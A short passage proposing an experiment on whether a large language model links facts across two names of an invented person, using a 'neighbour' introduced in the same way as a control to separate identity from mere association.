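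A direct experiment could teach a large model facts about an invented person, including a second name given either before or after the other facts. Some versions of the training data would also include identity examples for both names. The researchers would then teach the model one new fact under each name and ask about it under the other, so the model would not have to produce a name. As a comparison, they should introduce a neighbour in the same number of sentences as the alias. The shortcut that linked Ann to her boss's city could make facts spread to the neighbour too. If facts spread to the neighbour as easily as to the alias, the model has learned an association unrelated to identity.
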